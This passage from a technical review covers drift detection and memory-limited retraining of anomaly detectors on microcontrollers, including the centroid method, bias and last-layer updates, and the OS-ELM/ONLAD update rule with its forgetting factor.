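|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 11) | (10.0, 5.4) | 1.4 |
| 2 | (11, 12) | (10.2, 6.5) | 2.7 |
| 3 | (9, 12) | (10.0, 7.3) | 3.3 |
| 4 | (10, 13) | (10.0, 8.0) | 4.0 |

The distance passes 3 at the third reading, but the device waits until the end of the window to decide. By then the distance is 4.0, which is enough to start a rebuild. If a door had slammed instead, giving one reading of (10, 12) followed by three of (10, 4), the recent centroid would have ended at (10, 5). The distance would have been 1, and the device would not have retrained.

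The method is slow to detect drift when there are many training readings, because the recent centroid still carries their weight. If n starts at the number of training readings, a change of size D takes about n·θ/(D − θ) new readings to reach a drift threshold θ. In the example, the new readings lie 8 away from the trained centroid on average. With the same centroid and threshold but 40 training readings instead of four, reaching the threshold would take 24 new readings, or six windows in a row. With 4,000 training readings, it would take 2,400. Yamada and Matsutani mention giving newer readings more weight, which would shorten the wait.

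Some changes never trigger a rebuild. If D is smaller than θ, the recent centroid never moves far enough to reach the threshold, even if the new readings keep setting off the alarm. A loose mount that lowers the anomaly scores doesn't even start a check.

Another weakness is that distances become less informative when readings have many values, as Luys and Verbeke argue in *Disentangled Latent Space-based Drift Detection for Efficient Model Monitoring in Edge MLOps*. The drift threshold makes this worse. It is built from single readings, whose noise adds up over all 511 values of a fan spectrum, while most of that noise averages out in the centroids. A real shift in a few frequency bands may therefore be small compared with the threshold.

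### Results on network traffic

The main accuracy test used NSL-KDD, a public collection of network connections for testing intrusion detection. Yamada and Matsutani kept two labels, normal traffic and an attack called neptune, and trained one autoencoder for each on 2,522 connections. The test stream had 22,701 connections, and its distribution changed at the 8,333rd. Accuracy here means choosing correctly between two known labels, which is easier than recognising a fault the model has never seen.

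| Method | Accuracy | Readings from change to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Quant Tree | 96.8% | 296 |
| SPLL | 96.3% | 296 |
| Centroid method, window 100 | 96.0% | 843 |
| Centroid method, window 250 | 95.5% | 993 |
| Centroid method, window 1,000 | 92.5% | 1,263 |
| No drift detector, no retraining | 83.5% | – |
| Constant updating with forgetting | 65.7% | – |

The loss of 3.8 to 4.3 percentage points in the abstract, measured against the batch tests, is for the largest window. With a window of 100 readings, the loss is 0.3 to 0.8 points and the gain over a frozen model is 12.5 points.

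Most of the delay comes from the centroid moving slowly. With windows of both 100 and 250, the check that detected the drift began about 743 readings after the change. Yamada and Matsutani likewise attribute the delay to a drift threshold that was large compared with the distance the centroids moved, and suggest tuning it by hand. Delay alone does not explain why the largest window did so badly. It detected the drift 420 readings later than the smallest, or 1.9 per cent of the stream, but its accuracy was 3.5 points lower. If the accuracy figure covers the whole stream, the rebuilt model must have been worse as well.

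Constant updating did worse than no updating. Its accuracy fell even before the change, when there was nothing to adapt to. The forgetting factor was 0.97, which leaves a reading from 100 steps earlier with about 5 per cent of its original weight, so the model gradually lost what it had learned from the training set. Yamada and Matsutani take the result as evidence that the forgetting factor is hard to tune, but they tried only one value on this data, and a factor closer to 1 might have done better.

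The centroid method's advantage is its low memory use. On the fan data it used 69 kB, compared with 619 kB for Quant Tree and 1,933 kB for SPLL, and it was the only one of the three that fitted on the Pico. Computing the distances on the Pico added about 11 milliseconds to each 149-millisecond prediction.

### What the fan tests measured

Yamada and Matsutani also measured how quickly the method detects sudden, gradual and recurring changes in their streams of cooling-fan vibration. The table gives the number of readings between the change and its detection.

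| Window | Sudden (holes in a blade) | Gradual (chipped blade) | Recurring (chipped blade for 50 readings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 161 | 22 |
| 50 | 60 | 157 | 62 |
| 150 | 160 | 257 | not detected |

A very short window detects drift only slightly sooner. In the sudden case, the windows of 50 and 150 readings began their successful checks about 10 readings after the change, while the window of 10 needed several attempts and signalled drift only seven readings before the window of 50. In the recurring case, the window of 50 signalled drift 12 readings after the healthy fan had returned, so the device would have rebuilt its model for a change that was already over. The longest window contained mostly healthy readings and did not signal drift, which is correct if the operator wants to ignore such episodes.

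The "drift" here was a broken fan with holes in the blade. At one reading a second, the device would detect the damage after about a minute and begin to rebuild its model on readings from the broken fan, which an operator probably would not want. The centroids show that the data have changed, but not whether the change is harmless.

In the journal version, Sunaga and colleagues tested a harmless change. They trained on fan spectra from a silent room, at three speeds and at standstill, and switched at the 400th reading to spectra recorded near a ventilation fan. The centroid method was 33.6 points more accurate than the same model without a drift detector and 33.5 points more accurate than constant updating. It was also up to half a point more accurate than both batch tests and needed fewer readings to detect the change. On NSL-KDD with different attacks, it came within 0.9 points of the batch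 tests and again detected the change sooner, so the method is not always as slow as it was in the earlier test.

This is good evidence that a drift detector can restore a small model after the background noise changes. But the test stream contained no damaged fan, and in the earlier fan streams the damaged fan was itself the drift. Neither experiment shows that a device can adapt to the ventilation fan and then still raise an alarm for a chipped blade.

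### Label-free drift detectors since 2025

Luys and Verbeke tested a related detector on a motor with healthy, damaged and misaligned bearings. The drift was a switch in speed between 10 and 30 revolutions a second. An encoder compresses each vibration reading, to two numbers in the simplest case, and a small classifier predicts the bearing type. The device counts a reading as drifted if its compressed form lies further from the centroid for that type than the spread of the training data. To avoid reacting to single outliers, it signals drift only when the share of drifted readings among the last few exceeds a limit.

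The detector found all three speed changes, within three readings on average and with no false signals, while a competing method missed one. The detector used 224 kB. Because it stores the centroids of earlier conditions, it can also recognise when a previous speed returns and restore the matching model.

The results probably overstate performance, because Luys and Verbeke tuned the settings on the same dataset they used for evaluation. In one of the two best configurations, a single drifted reading among the last ten was enough to signal drift, which removes most of the protection against outliers. They measured memory use on a laptop and left microcontrollers to future work. The detector could distinguish a speed change from a damaged bearing because it had labelled examples of damage. Retraining for a new condition also uses labels and takes place on a server.

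*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor designed to separate harmful changes from harmless ones without labels after deployment. D3M samples many plausible sets of predictions for the new inputs and measures how strongly they disagree. It needs only ordinary forward passes through the model and no stored training data, which would suit a small device. However, its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and it works on class probabilities, which a plain autoencoder does not produce.

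Other recent drift detectors are less directly tied to sensors. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) reports F1-scores of 0.80 to 1.00 for detecting drift in an anomaly detector for wireless links. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) adapts control charts, which have long been used to monitor production processes, to run without labels on limited computing resources.

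Few of these methods are used in embedded anomaly detection. Most systems are either designed for conditions that don't change or rely on the cloud for retraining, according to the review *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025). *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (2026) assumes that the device lacks the memory to detect a shift. That may be reasonable for the camera-equipped device it considers, but the 69 kB fan detector shows that some sensors have enough memory.

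False signals are a practical problem for all of these detectors, because a drift detector on a sensor repeats its test indefinitely. At one reading a second and 235 readings a batch, Quant Tree would run about 368 tests a day. If one test in a thousand gave a false signal, the device would retrain unnecessarily about every three days. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five label-free tests on census data for 30 simulated days without drift. The population stability index, a popular way to compare histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. Maximum mean discrepancy almost never raised a false alarm, but missed nearly all of the real changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one value at a time, had the best balance between false alarms and missed changes.

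Requiring several tests to agree reduces false signals but adds some delay. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), engineers installed a planned software update on a parking service, and processor use then swung between zero and nearly full load. Three drift detectors had to agree before the alarm was raised, which happened about ten minutes after the update. Requiring agreement could not have filtered out this change, because it was real. The engineers knew it was intended because they had installed the update.

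A system can also combine several retraining triggers. *Tiny Machine Learning for Concept Drift* (2021), an early method for very small devices, combined constant updating with a drift detector. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) collects doubtful readings in a buffer and retrains when it detects drift, when the buffer is full, or when too much time has passed without an update. One of its drift tests compares the model's output with a vehicle driver's actions, so the driver supplies labels unintentionally. A fan has no driver, but it may have a technician who can respond when the sensor detects drift and decide whether to press the train button. The old model would keep raising false alarms until the technician came.

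## Choosing what to update within the device's memory

Once a technician or a drift detector triggers retraining, an update can change anything from the device's alarm threshold to every weight in its network. Retraining the whole network takes several times more working memory than the network itself, so the chip's memory limits which updates are possible.

### The memory budget

Pavan and colleagues divide the working memory of a learning device into four parts, which the chip may have to hold at the same time:

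total = feature extractor + data buffer + learning step + model

The feature extractor turns raw samples into the model's input, for example vibration into a spectrum. The data buffer holds the readings the device will learn from. The learning step needs room for intermediate results and for gradients, which measure how the error changes with each parameter. The model's share covers only the parameters that may change, since frozen ones can stay in flash. Firmware also takes up memory, though most of the surveyed works treat the chip's whole memory as available.

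Suppose engineers want to train the fan autoencoder by backpropagation. With 256 inputs, 32 hidden nodes and 256 outputs, it has 16,384 weights and 288 biases (constants that each node adds to its result), each taking up four bytes. The device collects 200 spectra and trains on them repeatedly in batches of 32.

| Part | Contents | KiB |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | 512 raw vibration samples | 2 |
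| Data buffer | 200 spectra of 256 values | 200 |
| Learning step | 16,672 gradients | 65 |
| Learning step | 288 activations for each of 32 readings | 36 |
| Model | 16,672 parameters | 65 |
| Total | | 368 |

The Raspberry Pi Pico has 264 KiB of memory, so this plan does not fit. Without the buffer, the total is 168 KiB and appears to fit easily. Pavan and colleagues find that the buffer is often the largest term, yet papers on more efficient backpropagation usually leave it out. These papers compare the model and learning step with and without the proposed saving, and many include no test of the complete system on a device, where the data would also have to fit in memory.

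The plan can be made to fit. Storing each spectrum value in one byte instead of four shrinks the buffer to 50 KiB and the total to 218 KiB. The device can also process a batch one reading at a time and add up the gradients, which cuts the activations from 36 KiB to about 1 KiB. This works when no layer depends on the batch as a whole, according to *Multi-modal On-Device Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation on Ultra-low-power MCUs* (2025). Using Adam, a popular training algorithm, would add 130 KiB because it keeps two extra numbers for every parameter.

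A device can avoid the buffer by learning from each reading once and then discarding it, but it then needs more readings to learn the same thing. OS-ELM is designed to work this way, making an exact update to a small network after every reading.

### New thresholds and score scales

To reset its alarm threshold, the device needs only recent anomaly scores from normal readings. It sorts them and picks a high percentile as the new threshold. This corrects for a uniform rise or fall in the scores but doesn't change how the detector ranks readings.

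The number of scores limits how rare the false alarms can be. With n normal scores, roughly a fraction 1/(n + 1) of new readings will score above the highest one. A false-alarm rate of 0.13 per cent therefore requires about 770 scores. These occupy only 3 KiB, but a sensor that takes one reading a minute needs 13 hours to collect them. Assuming a shape for the upper end of the distribution can shorten the wait, but the assumption may be wrong. Pavan and colleagues list one industrial anomaly detector that fits a Weibull distribution, often used for extreme values, on a chip with 264 kB of memory.

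A machine that alternates between operating conditions may need a separate score scale for each. Mkrtchian (2026), in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, tested this on the DCASE data, with their 990 source and ten target clips per machine. The raw score of a clip is again its distance from the nearest stored normal clip, measured with a frozen audio network such as BEATs. The method then estimates which condition the clip comes from and replaces the raw score with its rank among that condition's normal scores. Because ten scores give only a coarse ranking, the method can mix in the rank among all 1,000:

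calibrated score = (n · rank in own condition + m · rank among all) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of normal clips from the condition, and m sets the weight of the pooled rank. Suppose a clip assigned to the target condition scores higher than half of the ten target clips and higher than 99 per cent of all clips. Its calibrated score is an ordinary 0.5 when m = 0 and rises to 0.745 when m = 10.

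Setting m = 0 raised the official contest score on the 2025 test machines from 55.8 to 59.3 without changing the network. The score rose from 58.0 to 63.7 on the 2023 machines, barely changed on the 2024 machines, and fell from 58.7 to 56.3 on the 2025 development machines. The toy car shows how the score can fall, since its target AUC rose from 59 to 85 but its source AUC fell from 76 to 35. Only 6 per cent of its faulty clips scored higher than all ten normal target clips, so a faulty clip assigned to the target condition received an unremarkable rank and dropped below many healthy source clips.

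The false-alarm rate was also hard to control. A threshold meant to flag 10 per cent of normal clips flagged about 21 per cent, because the test recordings differed from the training recordings even within a condition. Mkrtchian used audio networks with 81 to 90 million parameters on a graphics card. The calibration needs little more than a sorted list of 1,000 scores, about 4 kB, so it could also be applied to the scores from a small autoencoder, but that combination is untested here.

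### Means, spreads and cluster centres

Some detectors have no network to retrain because their model is a set of averages. As in the centroid method, a device can update the mean of a measurement with each new value x and then discard the value. If this moves the mean from μ to μ′, the sum S of the squared deviations changes to

S′ = S + (x − μ)(x − μ′)

The standard deviation is the square root of S′/n, where n is the number of values so far, including x. The device stores two numbers per measurement and a counter, and doesn't need to store a buffer or gradients. For the 256 values of a fan spectrum, that takes 2 KiB.

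Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs*, monitored a mini-fridge this way, using five features of its electric current, including how long the compressor stayed on. The anomaly score is the average number of standard deviations by which the features differ from their means. The program used 3.3 kB of working memory, including space for 1,000 raw current samples. Over 14 days it caught every staged anomaly and raised no false alarms, but the test covered only one fridge. One of the anomalies was a higher thermostat setting, which an owner who wanted the fridge colder would consider a new operating condition. Because the device froze the means after the initial training, it could have kept reporting the new setting as a fault.

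Separate means and spreads also don't capture how features vary together. If a compressor normally draws more current when it runs longer, a short run at high current may be a fault even though both values are ordinary on their own. Cluster centres handle this better because each one describes a combination of values. K-means clustering assigns every reading to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its readings and repeats.

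In *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse* (2026), Albaiz and Amsaad fitted three centres to about 8,600 fridge records in three rounds, which took a minute on a microcontroller. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centre, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the training distances. K-means uses the same readings in every round, so this method does need a buffer. The fridge monitor read them from the microSD card where it had logged them, so they did not have to fit in working memory.

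A frozen network can supply better features for the averages. In *On-Edge Acoustic Continual Anomaly Detection*, Zewail, Ehab and colleagues (2026) used a network of 135,000 parameters, stored in less than 140 kB of flash, to reduce each second of sound to 32 numbers. The anomaly score is the distance between these numbers and a stored centre, which takes up 128 bytes. After each reading that scores below a fixed threshold, the device moves the centre a tenth of the way towards that reading. The centre can therefore follow a slow change, but a sudden change that pushes every reading over the threshold stops the updates when they are needed.

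The device computes the initial centre from 30 readings but gives each new one half the total weight, so if the readings are independent, the centre is about as noisy as a plain average of three. Two different boards made 20 and 22 mistakes on 182 machine recordings played through a laptop speaker. Zewail and colleagues did not compare the detector with and without updating, so these results give little evidence about whether moving the centre helps.

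Kargar and colleagues compared updating a model with leaving it fixed, though for image classification rather than anomaly detection. In their 610 kB model, a frozen network extracts features, and K-means assigns each image to the nearest centre and then moves that centre slightly towards it. Accuracy was about 5 points higher than with the original classifier on pictures of cats and dogs with increasing amounts of artificial noise, and the better version gained 6 points on orchard photographs of insects. But accuracy was the same, to the nearest point, when the centres never moved, so the gain came from replacing the network's final layer with a nearest-centre rule. One possible reason that moving the centres didn't help is that the steps are small, starting at a tenth of the distance to the image and shrinking as images accumulate. Small steps protect the centres from outliers, but they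 also make the model slow to follow a late change.

### Normalisation layers, biases and the last layer

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which put the values in each channel on a common scale. Akbulut, Geier and Schlichtmann (2026), in *MemFLoRA*, give the formula for a trained layer with its statistics fixed. It turns a value z into a·z + b, where

a = γ / √(σ² + ε) and b = β − a·μ

In a batch normalization layer, the mean μ and variance σ² come from data, the scale γ and shift β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. To adapt the layer, the device runs new readings through the network and replaces the old μ and σ² with newly measured values. This update needs no backward pass and stores two running statistics per channel.

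The same operation works on the input of an autoencoder that has no such layers. If a loose mount halves every vibration value, it also halves the mean and standard deviation, so normalising with the new figures gives the network the same input as before. But this can only shift and stretch each channel, so it can't teach the network the new pattern of peaks that appears when a fan changes speed. Pavan and colleagues list one method that adapts normalisation layers after a change detector fires. Its developers tested it on image data but did not run it on a microcontroller.

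Further repairs require gradients, and some gradients take less memory to compute than others. Let x be the input to a layer and g the gradient at its output. The gradient of each weight is an entry of x multiplied by an entry of g, so the device has to keep x until the backward pass. The gradient of a bias is an entry of g and doesn't depend on x, so updating only biases avoids storing most activations. *TinyUDE* (2026) describes this approach together with small trainable add-on modules.

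In an autoencoder, the output biases add the same spectrum to every reconstruction. If a ventilation fan adds a steady hum, the biases can learn the part of the hum that the rest of the network fails to reproduce. In a linear autoencoder, this restores the old anomaly scores exactly. A new threshold cannot do that, because the unreproduced hum may add to the error caused by a fault or partly cancel it, and so change how sounds rank by anomaly score. If the hum varies in strength, the biases remove only its average.

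Updating the last layer lets the model adapt more. In the fan autoencoder, this layer is the decoder, which rebuilds the spectrum from the 32 hidden values and has 33 KiB of parameters. It can learn new combinations of peaks, but it cannot restore information that the frozen encoder has discarded. Updating only the decoder doesn't allow a smaller buffer either, because the device must keep full spectra for the decoder to learn to reproduce. A classifier's last layer can instead learn from short lists of features and labels.

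Matsutani, Sunaga and colleagues compared such updates on the cooling-fan data in *Skip2-LoRA* (2024). They trained a three-layer classifier on spectra recorded in a quiet room to distinguish stopped, healthy and damaged fans, then retrained it on 470 labelled spectra recorded near a ventilation fan. The table shows its accuracy on other spectra recorded near the ventilation fan.

| What they updated | Damage: holes in a blade | Damage: chipped blade |
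|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| All biases | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Last layer | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Adapters from every layer to the output | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| All weights and biases | 98.7% | 88.1% |

Adapters are small trainable modules added to a frozen network. Here each one compresses a layer's input to a few numbers and uses them to correct the final output. Updating everything worked best for the blade with holes, but for the chipped blade it did worse than updating the last layer. That difference may be chance, because results for the chipped blade varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for the full update.

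The frozen layers produce the same results each time a spectrum is reused, so the device can compute them once and store them. Together with the adapters, which need only a short backward pass, this cut training time by about 90 per cent compared with a method that trains the same number of parameters. But the stored results take up 358 KiB on top of the 470 KiB of spectra. Matsutani and colleagues ran the test on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a $15 computer much more capable than a microcontroller. They also had labelled examples of the damaged fan in the new noise, which a deployed anomaly detector would lack.

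### Selected weights or the whole network

Bias-only and last-layer updates save the most memory in convolutional networks, which apply the same few weights across the whole input. A layer with 32 input channels, 32 output channels and a kernel width of five has 5,120 weights, which take up 20 KiB. It produces 8,192 outputs for each 256-value spectrum, and storing them for a batch of 32 spectra takes 1 MiB. Training fewer weights therefore saves little memory if the device still has to store all those outputs.

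*On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) made it possible to train parts of an image network on an ordinary microcontroller. Its sparse update changes only the layers and channels that contribute most to accuracy, and its software removes the unused parts of the backward pass before the program reaches the device. According to the survey *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026), the sparse update needs about 138 kB of extra memory, 3.6 times less than updating the last several layers, and was also more accurate. The complete system reduced peak memory about 21-fold compared with full backpropagation.

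A sparse update can repair features in the early layers, which a last-layer update does not change. But if engineers select before installation which weights to update, their choice reflects the changes they expected. Later methods surveyed by Pavan and colleagues adapt the selection to the task, train with small integers or replace the backward pass with a second forward pass. Another method estimates gradients by perturbing all the parameters at random and comparing two resulting errors. It stores no activations, but *TinyUDE* notes that the estimates become noisier as the number of parameters grows, which restricts the method to very small networks.

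*MemFLoRA* shrinks the stored outputs. At each position along the input, a frozen random projection reduces a layer's channels to r numbers, and trainable weights turn these into a correction to the layer's output. The weight gradients then depend only on the r numbers, so with 32 channels and r = 2, the device keeps two values per position instead of 32, plus one bit per output to record whether the activation function let it through. On data from body-worn motion sensors, the method used 95 to 97 per cent less peak training memory than full retraining and was at least as accurate as comparable adapters. But the memory formula of Akbulut and colleagues has no term for the stored training readings, so this saving doesn't account for the buffer that holds them.

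Retraining the whole network can capture any new normal pattern that is present in the readings and within the model's capacity. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) does this with a group of autoencoders. When enough of them detect drift, the system replaces each with a newly initialised one and trains it on a stored window of recent data. It also resets the alarm threshold, which is necessary after any update that changes the reconstructions because the old threshold was set for the old model's scores. Replacing the model discards everything the old one learned, and the new one still cannot recover a fault that noise has masked.

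### Which chips can hold the update

The table compares the chip classes in the survey by Pavan and colleagues. Cortex-M0, M4 and M7 are processor designs from the company Arm, in increasing order of computing power. The power figures are mostly estimates from data sheets, but those for the parallel chips were measured.

| Chip class | Clock | Working memory | Active power | Examples of what the surveyed works update |
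|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor inside the sensor | 5–10 MHz | 8 kB | about 1 mW | Class averages, small calibration networks |
| Cortex-M0 | 48–240 MHz | 20–520 kB | 10–50 mW | Linear classifiers, a fitted distribution |
| Cortex-M4 | 64–180 MHz | 60–400 kB | 20–60 mW | A small network behind a frozen one |
| Cortex-M7 | 84–480 MHz | 64–512 kB | 100–600 mW | Selected weights of a deeper network |
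| Parallel low-power chips | 100–400 MHz | 15 kB–64 MB | 10–66 mW | Networks trained on new and stored old data |

The fan autoencoder's 65 KiB of parameters would not fit on the in-sensor processor, but the means and spreads of 256 spectrum values would. Backpropagation on the Pico is limited by memory, and it is also slow because Cortex-M0-class processors have no floating-point hardware. A chip with 512 kB could hold the full 368 KiB plan.

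Parallel chips divide the work among up to nine small cores and use less energy per operation than a single fast core. They seem well suited to retraining, and they run most of the surveyed systems that have to learn new conditions without forgetting old ones. Pavan and colleagues warn that these chips are harder to program, cost more and have no development kit on general sale. Some newer microcontrollers include an accelerator for neural networks, but its software is almost entirely for prediction and does not compute gradients. The accelerator could still speed up a frozen feature extractor, where most of the surveyed systems do their heaviest computing.

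### Why applications ignore the savings

Methods that reduce the resources backpropagation needs form the largest group in the survey, yet none of the surveyed works built around a real application uses them. Pavan and colleagues find no technical incompatibility. They attribute the gap to the narrow focus of the research, which makes one component more efficient while the real obstacle may be the buffer or the supply of labels. The methods papers assume plenty of labelled data, mostly images. For the applications that worked in practice, developers planned from the start how the device would get its labels, or chose a task that needs none.

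For the fan autoencoder, storing the 200 buffered spectra at one byte per value saves 150 KiB, while eliminating activations entirely would save only 36 KiB. The autoencoder needs no fault labels, but someone or something still has to confirm that the spectra came from a healthy fan.

The gap may be starting to close. The 2025 depth-estimation system, which the survey does not list, updates only selected layers of a neural network for camera images, running on a parallel chip called GAP9. Even with that saving, its working buffer takes 355 kB, and stored data that exceed the chip's 1.5 MB go to external memory.

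## Retraining a small autoencoder one reading at a time

OS-ELM trains on each reading only once, yet its output weights are the best fit to all the readings so far. *A Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector for Edge Devices* (Tsukada, Kondo and Matsutani, 2020) presents ONLAD, an anomaly detector built on this principle. ONLAD is the most fully documented method for retraining an autoencoder on a small device. Sunaga and colleagues' fan sensor and ROHM's microcontrollers use versions of the same network.

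### Random input weights and exact output weights

ONLAD is an autoencoder with one hidden layer. Let x be a reading, as a row of n values. The hidden layer has N nodes and turns x into a row of N hidden values:

h = G(xα + b)

Here α is an n × N matrix of input weights, b contains one bias for each hidden node, and G is the activation function, which acts on each value separately. The reconstruction is r = hβ, where β is an N × n matrix of output weights. The anomaly score is the mean squared error between x and r.

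The device fills α and b with random numbers at the start and never changes them, so only β learns. This design is an extreme learning machine (ELM). Its hidden values are random mixtures of the whole spectrum, whereas a trained encoder would pick out the patterns that matter for the fan. In return, training becomes a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line through points. The hidden values are known and only the weights on them are unknown, so a formula gives the weights with the smallest total squared error. If the rows of X are k readings and the rows of H are their hidden values, that formula is

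β = (HᵀH)⁻¹HᵀX

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse. Backpropagation approaches its solution in small steps, and the autoencoders that Tsukada and colleagues trained that way needed 5 to 20 passes through the data.

### From refitting to updating

The formula as it stands requires all the readings at once. The online sequential version, OS-ELM, works from running sums instead. Let K stand for HᵀH, an N × N table. Reading number i, with hidden values hᵢ, adds one term to it:

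Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ + hᵢᵀhᵢ

The other sum, HᵀX, grows by hᵢᵀxᵢ. Before the new reading, HᵀX was equal to Kᵢ₋₁βᵢ₋₁, because βᵢ₋₁ solved the old least-squares problem. The new weights must therefore satisfy

Kᵢβᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁βᵢ₋₁ + hᵢᵀxᵢ = Kᵢβᵢ₋₁ + hᵢᵀ(xᵢ − hᵢβᵢ₋₁)

The second step replaces Kᵢ₋₁ with Kᵢ − hᵢᵀhᵢ. Writing P for the inverse of K gives the update:

βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + Pᵢhᵢᵀ(xᵢ − hᵢβᵢ₋₁)

The expression in brackets is the reconstruction error under the old weights, and Pᵢhᵢᵀ sets how far each weight moves in response. As readings accumulate, K grows and P shrinks, so each new reading changes the weights less, as in a running average.

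What remains is to get the new P without inverting K every time. For a batch of k readings with hidden values H, OS-ELM uses

Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ₋₁Hᵀ(I + HPᵢ₋₁Hᵀ)⁻¹HPᵢ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets has k rows and k columns. If the batch contains a single reading, that matrix is one number, and inverting it is a division:

Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ − (Pᵢ₋₁hᵢᵀ)(hᵢPᵢ₋₁) / (1 + hᵢPᵢ₋₁hᵢᵀ)

ONLAD always uses a batch of one. Tsukada and colleagues show that a batch of k readings never takes less arithmetic than k single updates, and that both give the same weights, unlike in backpropagation, where the batch size affects the result. By their formula, one update of the fan autoencoder, with 256 inputs and 32 hidden nodes, takes about 29,000 multiplications. The matrix P takes up 4 KiB, and the device no longer needs the 200 KiB of stored spectra or the 65 KiB of gradients that backpropagation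 required.

Tsukada and colleagues ran ONLAD on a board with a programmable logic chip, where an update took about a millisecond. The board drew 3.1 watts, far more than a microcontroller does, but the method doesn't need such hardware. Sunaga and colleagues wrote it in C/C++ for the Raspberry Pi Pico. They needed no numerical library because the update contains no matrix inversion.

### One update in numbers

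This example uses a network with two inputs and one hidden node. To keep the arithmetic easy, both input weights are 0.5 and there is no bias or activation function, so the hidden value is the average of the two inputs. The first two readings, from a quiet room, are (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their hidden values are 1 and 2, so K = 1² + 2² = 5 and P = 0.2. The least-squares weights are β = (1, 1), which reproduce both readings exactly.

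Someone then switches on the ventilation fan, and the next reading is (1, 3).

1. The hidden value is 2 and the reconstruction is (2, 2). The error is (−1, 1), which gives an anomaly score of 1.
2. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.8.
3. The new P is 0.2 − (0.4 × 0.4)/1.8 = 0.111. This is 1/9, as it should be, because K has grown from 5 to 9.
4. The weights move by 0.111 × 2 × (−1, 1) = (−0.22, 0.22), which makes them (0.78, 1.22).

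If the same reading came again, the network would reconstruct it as (1.56, 2.44) and give it a score of 0.31.

One reading had this much influence because the network had trained on only two others. If it had started with 1,000 quiet-room readings, half of them (1, 1) and half (2, 2), K would be 2,500, and 100 readings of (1, 3) in a row would have lowered the score for that reading only from 1 to 0.74. A detector that has run for months in a quiet room would take months to adapt to a noisy one.

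### What the forgetting factor does

To make old readings count for less, ONLAD multiplies K by the square of a forgetting factor f before adding each new reading:

Kᵢ = f²Kᵢ₋₁ + hᵢᵀhᵢ

This replaces Pᵢ₋₁ with Pᵢ₋₁/f² throughout the formula for P. The formula for β stays the same, and setting f = 1 gives the original OS-ELM.

Tsukada and colleagues adapted this from an earlier method, FP-ELM, which also penalises large output weights. The penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of K, so FP-ELM must invert a full N × N matrix at every step. Tsukada and colleagues dropped the penalty, which replaced the inversion with a single division and made training 3.2 times as fast on average, at the risk of overfitting.

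The factor appears squared because it scales each past error, and least squares then squares the errors. The updated weights minimise

‖xᵢ − hᵢβ‖² + f²‖xᵢ₋₁ − hᵢ₋₁β‖² + f⁴‖xᵢ₋₂ − hᵢ₋₂β‖² + …

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared errors over all n values. The weights 1, f², f⁴ and so on add up to 1/(1 − f²), which is roughly the number of readings the model remembers.

| Forgetting factor f | Readings remembered | Time span at one reading a minute | Weight of a squared error 100 readings old |
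|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 minutes | 0.004% |
| 0.97 | 17 | 17 minutes | 0.2% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 50 minutes | 13% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 8 hours | 82% |
| 1 | all | unlimited | 100% |

These memories are short for monitoring a machine. To cover a full day at one reading a minute, a sensor would need a factor of about 0.9997. If the constantly updated model in the NSL-KDD test applied its factor of 0.97 in this way, it was fitting only about 17 connections at a time, which would help explain why it did worse than a frozen model.

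An engineer who takes a factor from another source should check which convention it follows. *SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024) uses the usual control-engineering form, in which the factor multiplies the squared errors directly. A value of 0.99 in that form corresponds to f = 0.995 in ONLAD and gives a memory of 100 readings, twice as long as f = 0.99 gives in ONLAD.

In the small example, f = 0.99 makes K settle at about 126 in the quiet room, however long the detector has been running. After 100 readings of (1, 3), the score for that reading drops from 1 to about 0.01, compared with 0.74 without forgetting. But a quiet-room reading of (2, 2), which used to score 0, now scores 0.83, so the detector will raise a false alarm when the ventilation fan stops.

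### Starting up and staying stable

The device needs an invertible K before its first update. Each reading adds at most one independent direction to K, so this takes at least as many readings as there are hidden nodes, and Tsukada and colleagues ask for more. With 32 hidden nodes and one spectrum a second, collecting the readings takes just over half a minute. The readings also have to differ, because a repeated spectrum adds no new direction to K.

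K may have no true inverse, however many readings the network trains on. Tsukada and Matsutani (2021), in *An Overflow/Underflow-Free Fixed-Point Bit-Width Optimization Method*, ran OS-ELM on five datasets. For one of them, the network had 48 inputs, 64 hidden nodes and no non-linear activation function, so at most 49 of the 64 hidden values could vary independently and K had no true inverse. The entries of P reached about 170,000 on that dataset but stayed below 12 on the other four. An autoencoder with fewer hidden nodes than inputs avoids this particular problem.

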